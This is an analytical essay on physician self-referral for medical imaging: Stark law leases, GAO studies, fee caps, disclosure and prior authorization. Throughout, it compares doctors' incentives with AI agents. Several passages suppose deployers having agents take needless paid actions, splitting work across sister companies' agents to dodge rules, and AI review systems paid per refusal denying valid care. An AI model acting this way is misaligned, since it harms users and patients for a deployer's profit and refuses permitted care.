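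Whether a per-click fee meets those conditions depends on whether the rate or the total payment must stay constant. At a fixed rate of 200 per scan, a doctor earns 8,000 in a month with 40 scans and 12,000 in a month with 60, so income rises with the number of referrals. In 1993 the members of Congress who settled the law's final wording wrote in their report that rent could be based on units of service, as long as the rate did not fluctuate during the contract.

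The health department took ten years to adopt a ban on per-click leases for patients referred by the machine's owner. According to the appeals court judgment in *Council For Urological Interests v. Kathleen Sebelius* (Griffith and Henderson, 2015), the department proposed the ban in 1998, dropped it in its 2001 rule while acknowledging an "obvious potential for abuse", proposed it again in 2007 and adopted it in 2008. The ban took effect on 1 October 2009, according to Healthcare Law Insights. GAO describes how it applies to imaging machines, but the doctors who challenged it in court were urologists who leased surgical lasers to hospitals. They had a strong reason to work through hospitals, because in 2010 Medicare's base payment for prostate laser surgery was $3,138.81 in a hospital outpatient department and $1,720.77 in a separate surgical centre.

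On 12 June 2015, two of the three judges, Griffith and Rogers, held that the statute allowed the department to ban per-click leases, because Congress had given it power to add requirements that protect against abuse. But Henderson and Rogers held that the department had not justified the ban properly. The department had read the 1993 report as requiring the doctor's total rent to stay constant, when the report referred to the rate. Henderson placed this reading in the "cross-your-fingers-and-hope-it-goes-away school of statutory interpretation". The court sent the ban back to the department for reconsideration.

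The judges did agree on a related rule, which treats a doctor-owned group as providing any procedure it performs under contract with a hospital, even if the hospital sends the bill. The group's owners therefore generally cannot refer their Medicare patients for that procedure. Without this rule, doctors could have avoided the ban on ownership by having the hospital bill for the work.

The department reissued the per-click ban in November 2016 as part of Medicare's payment rules for 2017, this time relying on its power to add requirements. The ban took effect in January 2017. It covers only fees for patients whom the machine's owner refers, so a doctor who owns a machine may still charge by the scan for other patients.

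A doctor who receives a fixed monthly rent from a hospital earns nothing from one more referral during the lease. The hospital still earns a margin, though, and a doctor who sends many patients may hope for a higher rent at renewal, even though the statute forbids the parties to take referrals into account. Similarly, a company that supplies an agent with a paid tool can charge for each call or charge a fixed subscription. If the company also controls how often the agent calls the tool, a fixed subscription removes its immediate gain from extra calls.

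### Maryland's narrower exception

Several states passed their own bans in the early 1990s, and most exempted scans done within a doctor's practice. A table from the American College of Radiology, attached to Altenhofen's testimony, lists such exceptions in California, Illinois and Maine. Even Florida, whose survey had shown the extent of joint ventures, let group practices scan their own patients.

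Maryland's 1993 ban went further than the federal one. The state medical board described it as covering all kinds of health care practitioners and every type of health service, in a passage quoted in *Potomac Valley Orthopaedic Associates v. Md. State Bd. of Physicians* (Murphy, 2011), the judgment that later settled the law's meaning. It also applies regardless of who pays the bill, whereas the federal ban concerns Medicare patients. According to Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics, the state's attorney general advised in January 2004 that the law's in-office exception did not cover MRI unless radiologists alone ran the office. Under that advice, an orthopaedist could still X-ray a wrist in the office but could not refer a patient to the practice's own MRI machine.

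Orthopaedic practices had been doing that, and they argued that two exemptions elsewhere in the law allowed it, one for referrals within a group practice and one for services that the referring doctor directly supervised. A health insurer and a workers' compensation fund asked the medical board for a ruling. The board found that patients commonly saw an orthopaedist and had the MRI days or weeks later on a machine that the practice owned or leased. In December 2006 it ruled that such referrals were illegal.

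On 24 January 2011, Maryland's highest court ruled against twelve medical practices that had appealed, holding that the group practice exemption did not let an orthopaedic surgeon refer a patient to a colleague in the group for an MRI or CT scan on a machine in which the surgeon had a financial interest. According to the summary in the Office of the State Reporter's *Amicus Curiarum* (2011), the exemption for direct supervision applied only to referrals outside the practice and required the referring doctor to be present in the treatment area. Under the practices' reading, excluding MRI from the in-office exception would have had little purpose, because almost any group could have used another exemption instead. The court also noted that the legislature had rejected attempts to change the law in each of the previous four years.

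A legislature can keep the exception for quick tests and withdraw it for expensive scans, as Maryland's did, but the law's effect on the number of scans is hard to measure. The ban dates from 1993, yet practices were still referring patients to their own MRI machines in 2006, so comparing scans before and after 1993 would miss much of whatever effect the law had. Some practices may have stopped after the 2004 opinion and others only after the 2011 judgment. A study would also have to count scans at hospitals and radiology centres, because patients who no longer have an MRI at the orthopaedist's office may have one there instead.

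## Fee cuts and before-and-after studies, 2005 to 2012

Congress left the in-office exception in place, so doctors could still send patients to their own machines, but the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 reduced what they could earn by doing so. From 2007, Medicare could pay a doctor's office no more for certain scans than it paid a hospital outpatient department.

Most of the fee for a scan pays for running the machine, and the rest pays a doctor to read the image. GAO found that running the machine accounted for 79% of the fee for one type of pelvic CT in 2010. GAO also counted the MRI scans that Medicare patients had in doctors' offices and independent testing centres before and after the cap.

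| Year | Self-referred MRI scans (millions) | Spending on them ($ millions) | Other MRI scans (millions) | Spending on them ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 0.38 | 239 | 1.97 | 1,339 |
| 2005 | 0.48 | 347 | 2.30 | 1,817 |
| 2006 | 0.56 | 419 | 2.44 | 2,008 |
| 2007 | 0.62 | 297 | 2.43 | 1,279 |
| 2008 | 0.66 | 328 | 2.42 | 1,307 |
| 2009 | 0.71 | 361 | 2.34 | 1,280 |
| 2010 | 0.70 | 370 | 2.21 | 1,225 |

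In 2007, Medicare spending on self-referred MRI scans fell by 29%, while the number of those scans rose by 11%. Spending per scan fell from about $750 in 2006 to about $480 in 2007. From 2006 to 2010, the number of self-referred MRI scans rose by 25%, while the number of other MRI scans fell by 9%. Self-referred CT scans rose by 37% over the same period, and other CT scans rose by 5%.

### Why a lower price may not mean fewer scans

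Suppose a practice leases an MRI machine for 30,000 a month and spends 50 on each scan. At a fee of 750, each scan contributes 700 towards the lease, and the practice breaks even at 43 scans a month. At a fee of 480, each scan contributes 430, and the practice needs 70. It still gains from every extra scan, and it now needs 27 more scans a month to avoid a loss.

In the earlier scan model, a lower margin can raise or lower the threshold. If the clinic's margin drops from 200 to 120 and the clinic keeps giving it a weight of one half, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and fewer patients get a scan. But a clinic worried about its lease might start giving the margin full weight, which would lower the threshold to 0.09.

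Doctors who decide on scans can make up for a lower fee by ordering more, but radiologists who depend on other doctors' referrals cannot. A critic quoted in AuntMinnie's *Health Affairs articles explode self-referral myths* called this contrast ironic. Diagnostic Imaging reports that cardiologists' use of office imaging rose by 4% in 2007 and radiologists' by 1%. The radiologist David Levin suspected that cardiologists were ordering more scans to make up for the lower fees. *Self-Referral in Medical Imaging* (Kilani, Paxton and colleagues, 2011) states that the cap cut Medicare's imaging spending by 12.7% but that doctors who could self-refer ordered more scans to meet billing targets.

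The number of self-referred MRI scans kept growing after a price cut of more than a third, but GAO's figures do not show that the cap made doctors order more. It grew by 26% in 2005, 17% in 2006, 11% in 2007 and 6% in 2008, so growth was slowing before the cap and kept slowing after it. The figures also do not show how many of the self-referred scans were extra. When an orthopaedist who used to send patients to a radiologist buys a machine, the same scans are counted as self-referred. The total number of MRI scans in these settings was slightly lower in 2010 than in 2006.

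Growth rates can also exaggerate how much self-referral adds. Jean Mitchell, who had helped to survey Florida's joint ventures, studied a large Californian insurer's records for 2000 to 2004 in *Utilization trends for advanced imaging procedures* (2008). MRI use rose from 21.92 to 33.16 scans per 1,000 members, according to AuntMinnie's *Self-referral boosts imaging use for private payors* (2008). Health Imaging's *California Study* reports that among men aged 45 and over in southern California, self-referred MRI scans rose by 328% and radiologists' scans by 66%. But self-referred scans started from a very low rate. The 2004 figures imply that self-referring doctors added about 6 scans per 1,000 men and radiologists about 15. Mitchell's earlier study of California attributed only 11.5% of MRI scans to self-referring practices, according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging self-referral comes under scrutiny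 in California* (2007).

If a customer negotiates a lower price for each action an AI agent takes, the deployer could respond by having the agent take more actions. The deployer could do this faster than doctors could, by changing one setting for every user at once. But each action uses computing power, so extra actions would be unprofitable if the price fell below the cost of that computing. A scanner, by contrast, costs nearly the same to run whether or not it is in use, so an extra scan can be profitable even at a low fee.

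### Finding self-referral in unmarked claims

Medicare claims do not record whether the doctor who ordered a scan profits from it, so for its 2012 study GAO inferred this from the tax numbers under which doctors billed. GAO counted a scan as self-referred if the same doctor ordered and performed it, or if the ordering and performing doctors shared a tax number. It excluded claims for only reading an image, because the payment is too small to be much of an incentive. It also left out radiologists, who rarely refer patients for scans, and emergency doctors, who generally do not work in offices.

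GAO counted a doctor as self-referring after a single self-referred scan in the year. This rule probably widens the gap a little, because a doctor who orders seventy scans has more chances to use the practice's own machine than one who orders two. GAO may also have counted as self-referring some doctors who bill under the tax number of a business in which they have no financial interest, which would make the gap look smaller.

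In 2010, doctors who self-referred for MRI ordered an average of 36.4 MRI scans, and other doctors ordered 14.4. For CT, the averages were 73.2 and 32.3. GAO counted scans in every setting, including hospitals, so doctors could not have produced this gap just by moving scans into their own offices.

The gap might have arisen because self-referring doctors had more patients, so GAO compared doctors with similar numbers of Medicare patients. Among doctors with 50 or fewer, self-referring doctors ordered 1.8 times as many MRI scans as the others, and among doctors with more than 500, they ordered 2.4 times as many. For CT, the ratios ran from 1.4 to 1.7. The gap was similar in cities and rural areas. Judging by expected medical costs, self-referring doctors' patients were slightly healthier than other doctors' patients, so sicker patients are unlikely to explain the gap.

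The results by specialty were less consistent. Self-referring providers generally ordered more MRI scans in all seven specialties that GAO could compare, but more CT scans in only nine of thirteen. In the other four (family practice, internal medicine, neurology and physician assistants), providers who did not self-refer generally ordered more CT scans. Profiting from a machine evidently does not lead providers to order more scans in every kind of practice.

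Gazelle's 2007 study, which the American College of Radiology partly funded, used 18 million episodes of care from a private health plan. It compared doctors who sent all their imaging to themselves or to others in their own specialty with doctors who always used radiologists. *Same-specialty referring physicians use imaging more frequently, study finds* (Yee) reports that the same-specialty group used imaging 1.12 to 2.29 times as often, depending on the condition. After adjustment for patients' age and other illnesses, the ratios were about 1.2 to 3.2. The study classified doctors by specialty rather than ownership, so some in the same-specialty group may have earned nothing from the scans. According to the Harvard Gazette, imaging use varied much more within that group than among doctors who used radiologists, and Gazelle concluded that only some doctors were overusing it.

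Kilani and colleagues combined Gazelle's results with those of four older studies, including two by Hillman and colleagues and GAO's study of Florida. On average, patients of self-referring doctors were 2.48 times as likely to have imaging (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 3.24). Of the 334 papers they found, only 5 qualified. Radiologists carried out all the studies except GAO's.

All five studies compared different doctors, and those who already ordered many scans may have been the ones who bought scanners. Pooling the studies makes the average more precise but doesn't fix this problem. Kilani and colleagues also defined the rate among doctors with no financial stake as the medically correct one, which rules out the possibility that those doctors order too few scans. Their estimate that self-referral cost Medicare $3.6 billion in 2006 depends on this definition, and it counts all imaging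 payments to non-radiologists' offices as self-referred.

### Doctors who began to self-refer

GAO also followed individual doctors over time. Those it called "switchers" did not self-refer in 2007 or 2008 but did in 2009 and 2010, after buying or leasing a machine or joining a practice that already self-referred.

| Doctors | MRI scans ordered, 2008 | MRI scans ordered, 2010 | CT scans ordered, 2008 | CT scans ordered, 2010 |
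|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchers | 25.1 | 42.0 | 56.3 | 93.9 |
| Did not self-refer in any year | 20.6 | 19.2 | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Self-referred in every year | 47.0 | 45.4 | 89.6 | 87.3 |

The switchers' orders rose by 67% for both types of scan while orders in both comparison groups fell, so a general increase in imaging cannot explain the rise. A long-standing preference for scans is also a poor explanation, since the switchers had ordered slightly fewer CT scans in 2008 than doctors who never self-referred.

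However, the 67% includes doctors who changed jobs. A doctor who joins a larger group may see more patients, treat different complaints and pick up new colleagues' habits, all of which could increase scans even if the doctor earned nothing from them. GAO therefore looked separately at switchers who had stayed in the same practice. Their MRI orders rose by 21.0% and their CT orders by 14.4%. These estimates are more careful because they largely remove the effects of changing practices.

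The figures could still be too low because of how GAO decided who had stayed. It assumed that a doctor had not moved if the business where the doctor sent the most MRI or CT scans was the same from 2007 to 2010. A doctor who began sending most patients to the practice's new machine would not be counted as having stayed, so the figures may leave out the doctors who changed most.

The estimates could also be too high. GAO counted each doctor's orders without dividing them by the number of patients, so a doctor who saw more patients would seem more inclined to order scans. A practice might also have bought a machine because it expected to treat more people with back injuries, who would have needed scans anyway.

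### Cause or selection

*Acquisition of MRI equipment by doctors drives up imaging use and spending* (Baker, 2010) used Medicare claims from orthopaedists and neurologists, some of whom began billing for MRI between 1999 and 2005. Of the 11,844 orthopaedists, 3,535 began billing for MRI, and the number of scans their patients received within thirty days of a first visit then rose by about 38%. For neurologists the increase was nearly 20%.

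These doctors had ordered more MRI scans than their colleagues even before they began billing, according to HealthExec's *Health Affairs*, which supports the view that heavy users buy scanners. But their use had not been growing any faster. Before they began billing, the orthopaedists ordered about 20 more scans per 1,000 episodes than colleagues who never billed for MRI. In the first quarter after they began, they ordered about 45 more, and the wider gap lasted. The increase was large, since orthopaedists as a whole had started from 46 scans per 1,000 episodes, according to The Fiscal Times' *Fancy Imaging Equipment Runs Rampant Among Doctors*. A change in medical opinion probably doesn't explain it, because so many doctors would have had to change their minds about MRI in the same three months that their billing changed.

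Convenience could still explain part of the jump, because a new scanner makes scans easier to get at the same time as it makes them profitable. Likewise, when a deployer gives its agent a new paid tool, the tool makes an action both easier for the agent to take and profitable for the deployer.

The extra scans also seem to have led to further treatment. *The relationship between low back magnetic resonance imaging, surgery, and spending* compared patients with back pain who saw doctors before and after those doctors began billing for MRI. Having a scan because of this change raised the chance of surgery by 34 percentage points among orthopaedists' patients, but had no significant effect among primary care doctors' patients. The estimate assumes that acquiring a scanner affected surgery only by increasing scans, and would be too high if practices bought scanners while expanding their surgical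 work. An AI agent's unnecessary search could similarly lead to an unnecessary purchase, so counting only the first action may understate the cost to the user.

Another before-and-after comparison found no effect. *In-office magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) equipment ownership and MRI volume* (Ohsfeldt, Li and Schneider, 2015) compared 23 orthopaedic practices that acquired their first MRI machine between 2007 and 2009 with 23 that had none. The practices reported the dates themselves, so the study did not have to infer ownership from billing. In the year before the purchase, doctors in the buying practices ordered 1.46 MRI scans per 100 Medicare visits, compared with 0.60 in the other practices. Two years later the buyers' rate was 1.53, up 5%, and the other practices' rate had risen to 0.92. The study still found no effect after adjusting for practice size, patients' insurance and local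 conditions.

The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, some of whose members own scanners, supported the survey behind this study. The sample is small, and the groups were only loosely matched, with about 80% of the doctors in the buying group working in practices with more than ten providers, compared with 35% in the other group. By a rough calculation from the published results, the simplest comparison is too imprecise to rule out Baker's 38%, but the one with the most adjustments rules out a rise of more than about 13%.

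The doctors in Baker's study acquired their scanners when Medicare paid more for each scan, so the fee cap may explain some of the disagreement with Baker. It cannot explain the disagreement with GAO, whose switchers began to self-refer in 2009, when the cap was already in effect.

Doctors who already order many scans are more likely to acquire a scanner, so ratios such as 2.48 exaggerate the effect of ownership. But many doctors also order more once they can profit, probably by 15% to 40%. At Health Stop, X-rays rose 16% after the bonuses even though nobody acquired a machine, which suggests that money affects ordering apart from any effect of convenience. The study by Ohsfeldt and colleagues is a good reason to doubt that every practice responds this way.

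### How many of the extra scans were needless

GAO estimated that in 2010 self-referring doctors ordered over 400,000 more MRI and CT scans than they would have if they had ordered at the same rate as other doctors with the same specialty and practice size. The extra scans cost about $109 million, or 2.6% of the $4.2 billion spent on such imaging under Medicare's fee schedule for doctors. GAO thought the true cost was higher because its estimate left out specialties with fewer than 1,000 self-referring doctors. But GAO attributed the entire gap between the two groups to self-referral, including scans that doctors who order heavily would have ordered anyway.

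The estimate also does not show how many of these scans were needless, because GAO worked from bills rather than medical records. Some radiologists have tried to measure need by counting negative scans, which show nothing abnormal. Paxton, Lungren and colleagues (2012), several of whom had worked with Kilani, used this method to compare self-referred lower-back MRI scans with others. Abaluck and colleagues later used the same reasoning to estimate emergency doctors' thresholds.

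However, the share of negative scans is a crude measure. Suppose patients' chances of a useful finding are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. If doctors scan everyone whose chance is at least 0.15, 67.5% of scans are negative. Lowering that threshold to 0.05 adds 29% more scans, nine in ten of them negative, but raises the overall negative share only to 72.5%. Two groups of doctors can therefore have similar shares of negative scans even if one group scans many more patients. A negative scan may also have been worthwhile if it ruled out a tumour.

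Ohsfeldt and colleagues list the Paxton study among those that attribute extra imaging to self-referral, but they object that it compared different doctors instead of the same doctors before and after they bought a machine. A doctor with a high share of negative scans may have had the same share before the purchase.

### GAO's recommendations and the department's replies

GAO recommended that Medicare require a marker on each claim showing whether a scan was self-referred. It also recommended a lower fee when the same doctor orders and performs a scan, because that doctor has already reviewed the patient's history. It asked Medicare to find a way to check that self-referred scans were appropriate, such as advance approval or audits of doctors who refer many patients.

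The health department rejected the marker, arguing that it would be complex to administer and that doctors might mislabel referrals. It expected more from broader changes in payment, such as making networks of doctors and hospitals share responsibility for patients' care. GAO replied that the marker could be a short code like those Medicare already used on claims, and that monitoring self-referral without one would take considerable time and effort. GAO had the better argument, since it had just had to identify self-referrals using tax numbers. A marker would be even easier to use for AI agents, because a deployer's software could automatically record which actions earn the deployer money. An outsider would still need some way to check that the deployer kept the record honestly.

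The department also rejected the lower fee. It argued that doctors might order more scans to keep up their income, and that a practice could avoid the reduction by having one doctor order the scan and another perform it. It added that Medicare already paid less for second and later scans in the same session, and it doubted that the law allowed different fees for the same service.

The warning about income is plausible, but the 2007 fee cut gives it little support, since the growth of self-referred MRI slowed afterwards. The point about splitting the work is stronger, because self-referring doctors personally performed and read only about 10% of the scans they ordered, and a group could easily have reduced that share. Deployers could similarly have one company's agent place an order and a sister company's agent carry it out, so a rule aimed at a single agent or company would be easy to avoid.

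The department initially said it would consider checking whether self-referred scans were appropriate, though it lacked the legal power to require advance approval for them. By February 2024 it opposed that recommendation too, and GAO still listed all three as open.

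## Disclosure, checks on need and fixed payments since 2010

The 2005 law cut the fee for a scan but left the choice of scanner with the doctor who owned one. In 2010 Congress tried to give patients a say. Under the Affordable Care Act, a doctor who relies on the in-office exception for an MRI, CT or PET scan must tell the patient in writing that other places offer the same scan. (PET scans use a radioactive tracer to show how tissue is working.)

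### A list of other scanners

The duty took effect on 1 January 2011. The doctor must give the notice at the time of each referral, and a practice that doesn't can break the Stark law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Disclosure Requirements for MRI, CT and PET Scans* (2010). The notice must list at least five other suppliers within 25 miles of the doctor's office, according to the medical news site Healio (2017). Ordinary X-rays and ultrasound need no notice.

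CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, first proposed a stricter rule. *CMS Finalizes Written Disclosure Requirements*, from the law firm Proskauer, reports that the draft required a list of ten suppliers with their distances from the office, the patient's signature and a copy in the medical record. The final rule cut the list to five suppliers and dropped the other requirements. This reduced paperwork, but it also means that a patient's file need not show whether the patient saw the notice.

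A 2024 notice in the Federal Register still described the disclosure duty as binding, but nobody seems to have measured whether it changed where patients went or how many scans they had. GAO's counts of self-referral stop in 2010, just before the duty began. Because claims have no marker for self-referral, it is also hard to know how common the practice is now.

The effect is probably small, because the notice does not have to mention what the practice earns from the scan, and the list helps a patient choose where to have a scan but not judge whether it is necessary. An AI agent could contact all five suppliers and compare them, which few patients will do, but a deployer that owns one of the suppliers has little reason to allow this.

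### What disclosure does to advice

A more candid notice might not work better. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which some participants advised others on how much money was in a jar. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, the experiment involved 146 students and six jars holding between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisors could handle each jar for as long as they liked, while the estimators they advised saw it for ten seconds. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Advisors with a conflict of interest earned more when the estimator guessed high, and only some estimators learned of this.

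Advisors with a conflict of interest exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for this. If disclosure leads an advisor to add another $4 and the estimator subtracts only another $2, the estimate ends up $2 further from the true value.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisors may feel that it is acceptable to mislead a listener who has been warned, or they may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice. Only the first explanation depends on a human conscience. The second is strategic, so it could apply equally to a company writing instructions for its AI agent.

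The finding that advisors give more biased advice with disclosure has held up fairly well. Sah (2019) repeated the main advisor experiment from a follow-up paper, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and got the same result. Both experiments found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice, who did not discount it more or become less accurate.

In other experiments, however, disclosure improved the advice. Sah and Feiler (2020) list several in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*. Disclosure seems to help more when listeners can punish a bad advisor, or when the advisor's profession expects its members to put clients first. Both conditions hold to some extent in medicine, so the coin-jar experiment probably makes disclosure by doctors look worse than it is. But patients must keep working with their doctor, which creates a problem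 the estimators did not have. Sah and Feiler note that people can feel pressed to follow advice they distrust once the advisor has admitted a conflict.

Cain's doctoral dissertation reports that a disclosure rule can also lead advisors to avoid the technical conditions that trigger it, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Publicity may mostly deter people with little at stake. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that in states that publicly posted payments to doctors, payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose among those who had accepted more.

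### Asking permission before a scan

Private insurers acted more directly by requiring approval in advance, known as prior authorization. Many hired companies called radiology benefit managers to check whether each expensive scan a doctor requested was needed. The doctor's office submits the patient's symptoms and earlier treatment, and a clerk or a program compares them with written criteria. Doubtful requests go to a nurse or doctor, and the ordering doctor can usually argue the case by telephone.

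GAO recommended in 2008 that Medicare look into approaches of this kind. Private plans had told GAO that growth in their imaging spending fell from 10% or more a year to about 5% or less after they began requiring approval. These were the plans' own figures, without a comparison group, and imaging growth was slowing elsewhere then too. MedPAC later proposed prior authorization only for doctors who ordered unusually many scans. Medicare did neither. In 2023, less than 1% of traditional Medicare's spending on doctors' and outpatient services was for services that needed prior approval, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

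Medicare pays private Medicare Advantage insurers a fixed sum per member, so they keep what they do not spend. These insurers sometimes refuse requests that they should approve. In 2022 the health department's inspector general published a review of requests that large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused during one week of June 2019. The review found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, and that scans such as MRI were among the services most often affected.

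An approval requirement can also reduce care without refusing anything. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher quoted in KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026), argues that insurers save money partly because patients face waiting and inconvenience. This deterrent works badly against self-referral, because the doctors with the least reason to overtreat may be the first to give up. In the earlier scan model, suppose each request costs the clinic 50 in staff time. For a clinic that gives its margin full weight, the margin falls from 200 to 150 and the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.075, still far below the 0.15 that suits the patient. A doctor who earns nothing from the scan now loses 50 on each one. If that doctor gives the loss full weight, the threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.175, and some patients miss a scan they should have had.

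Insurers have since automated much of this work. KFF Health News cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of commercial insurers used AI tools, though insurers say they do not use AI to refuse requests. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) describes a rise in reports of blanket refusals made with AI's help. New limits on response times for most public-sector plans took effect in January 2026, and private insurers have promised to require approval for fewer services, according to Undark (2026).

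For an AI agent, a necessity check could take a fraction of a second, which would remove most of the waiting. But the checker would still depend on the facts it received, and the deployer that profits from the action would often supply them.

### Criteria built into the order

Congress chose a gentler check for Medicare in a 2014 law. Before ordering an MRI, CT, PET or similar scan for an outpatient, a doctor would have to consult software containing appropriateness criteria, which are expert rules about which scans suit which complaints. The software would report whether the order met the criteria, or that no criterion applied, and the doctor could order the scan whatever the result. Medicare would pay for the scan only if the claim showed that the doctor had consulted the software. Doctors whose orders departed most often from the criteria would eventually need prior authorization.

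Medicare had already run a trial of such software from 2011 to 2013. RAND, the research institute that evaluated the trial, found that the software could match only about a third of orders to a criterion. Among the orders it could rate, the share rated appropriate rose from about 74% to 81%. Some of that rise may reflect better ordering, but doctors entered the reasons for each scan themselves and could learn which entries the software rated well.

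The penalty was also poorly targeted, because the provider that performed the scan would lose the payment, even though the doctor who had failed to consult the software was usually someone else. The loss would reach the people who had made the decision only in a self-referring practice.

The programme was due to start in 2017, but CMS postponed it several times and began a test period without penalties in 2020. CMS suspended the programme from January 2024 and withdrew the regulations because it had found no workable way for its claims system to verify consultations as bills arrived without rejecting valid bills. The programme needed far more information on each claim than GAO's proposed marker for self-referred scans. An AI agent's software could record a consultation automatically, but the gap in the criteria would probably be wider for agents. Medicine has spent decades writing rules for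 scans, while few rules exist for, say, how many searches a purchase needs.

### Paying a fixed amount

A payer can avoid judging each scan by no longer paying for scans separately. According to GAO, Medicare's payment for a hospital stay includes the cost of running the scanner, although the doctor who reads the image still earns a separate fee. A bundled payment can cover a whole episode of care, such as a knee replacement and the recovery from it, and capitation covers all of a patient's care.

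In the scan model, a clinic that receives a fixed sum per patient and spends 50 to run each scan has a margin of −50. If it gives that margin full weight, its threshold becomes 350/2,000, or 0.175, slightly stricter than the patient would want. If the clinic has to buy the scan from a hospital for 500, the threshold rises to 0.40. A fixed payment can therefore cause mild or severe undertreatment, depending on what the scan costs the clinic.

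The best evidence on undertreatment comes from RAND's health insurance experiment in the 1970s and 1980s, which randomly assigned some families in Seattle to a prepaid medical group. Those families had about 40% fewer hospital admissions than families with fee-for-service care, and on average their health was about as good. But people with low incomes who were already ill appeared to do worse. The experiment predates most modern imaging, so it is stronger evidence about capitation in general than about scans.

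Shared savings is a weaker version. Doctors and hospitals form a network and still collect fees, but if their patients cost Medicare less than a target, the network keeps part of the difference. Schwartz and colleagues (2015) studied the first year of one such programme, Pioneer, and found that patients' use of services with little medical value, including some scans, fell by about 2% more than among other patients. The effect was small, but it is encouraging that the fall was in services patients rarely need.

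The effect may be small partly because each practice keeps its own fees but splits the savings with the rest of its network. Suppose Medicare pays $500 for a scan and lets the network keep half of any savings. An extra scan then costs the network $250 in lost savings. If ten practices share that loss equally, the practice that owns the scanner loses $25 but earns its $200 margin on the scan.

The self-referral ban also restricted networks, because a hospital that rewarded doctors for keeping patients' costs down had a financial relationship with them. New exceptions took effect in January 2021. One covers networks that bear the full cost of their patients' care, and another covers doctors who stand to lose at least 10% of what they receive under the arrangement. A third requires no financial risk but has more conditions on paperwork and monitoring. All three forbid payments that encourage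 doctors to withhold necessary care. The first two are easier to justify, because the ban is less necessary when extra services cost the network or the doctor money. The third can cover doctors who still earn more when they provide more services.

### Paying the reviewer for each refusal

In January 2026 Medicare introduced a new kind of check in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a technology company assigned to each state reviews requests for 13 kinds of service, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. The model does not yet cover imaging, but a June 2025 planning document lists MRI as a possible addition, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records.

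Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can request approval before providing a service, or provide it and have Medicare hold the bill until the company has reviewed it. The company normally has three days to decide. Software can help with every decision, but a clinician must review a request before the company refuses it on medical grounds.

The company earns 25% of what Medicare would typically have paid for a service it refuses, and nothing for one it approves. CMS first deducts a percentage to account for claims its ordinary contractors were already refusing in 2025. A poor quality score lowers the payment by 5% or 10%. If Medicare usually pays $800 for a service, a refusal that stands earns the company up to $200, or $180 with the worst quality score. Medicare reimburses its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional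 Review Act* (2026).

This reverses the clinic's incentive. Suppose WISeR covered the scan from the earlier model and the reviewer gave full weight to a payment of 200 for denying it. The reviewer would approve the scan only when 2,000p − 300 exceeded 200, which would raise the threshold to 0.25. A patient with a 0.20 chance of a useful finding would miss a scan worth 100 to them on average.

A doctor who profits from scans and a reviewer who profits from refusals do not balance each other, because both must agree to a scan. If the clinic requests every scan above 0.05 and the reviewer approves only those above 0.25, the patient gets only the scans above 0.25.

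CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. The company loses its payment for a refusal if it approves the request when the doctor resubmits it, or if an appeal succeeds. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the company pays for each new review, so a careless refusal can be expensive. CMS also audits decisions and can dismiss a company that performs badly.

Most of these safeguards depend on someone contesting the refusal. When a patient gives up, the company earns as much from a wrong refusal as from a right one, unless an audit catches it. The quality score cannot offset this, because even the worst score leaves the company with 90% of its payment.

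A better-designed safeguard exempts doctors who submit at least ten requests and have 90% or more of them approved. Companies may set a lower threshold, and the one in Washington uses 80%, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026). Approvals cost the company money and earn it nothing, so it has its own reasons to exempt these doctors. But exempt doctors skip most checks for at least a year, and some may start to order more once exempt.

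WISeR is closer to the AI case than any example from medical imaging. Each company deploys an AI system and earns money from refusals, which the system helps to produce. If the system refused too much, it would be volume-seeking, with refusals as the actions. One difference is that a clinician has to confirm each medical refusal, but EFF points to research showing that an AI's recommendation often influences the person reviewing it.

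### WISeR's first results

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared health records from the six WISeR states with records from the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in those six states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the changes before adjustment.

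| Services | WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other services that WISeR covers | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for WISeR but not yet covered | −2% | +5% |

The services in the last row serve as a check because they needed no new approval. Their use fell by about 7% relative to other states. The difference was not statistically significant, but if it is real, something besides WISeR was also reducing care in those states. However, the records include patients outside Medicare, to whom the new rules did not apply, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger than these figures show.

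The fall was greatest in the first three months, when delays were also worst, and then shrank. According to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026), CMS told the New Jersey company in February that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. CMS also learned that the Arizona company had sent no decision letters. Some of the missing care was therefore probably late rather than refused. Barnett thought doctors might be adapting quickly to the new system, which could also explain why the effect faded.

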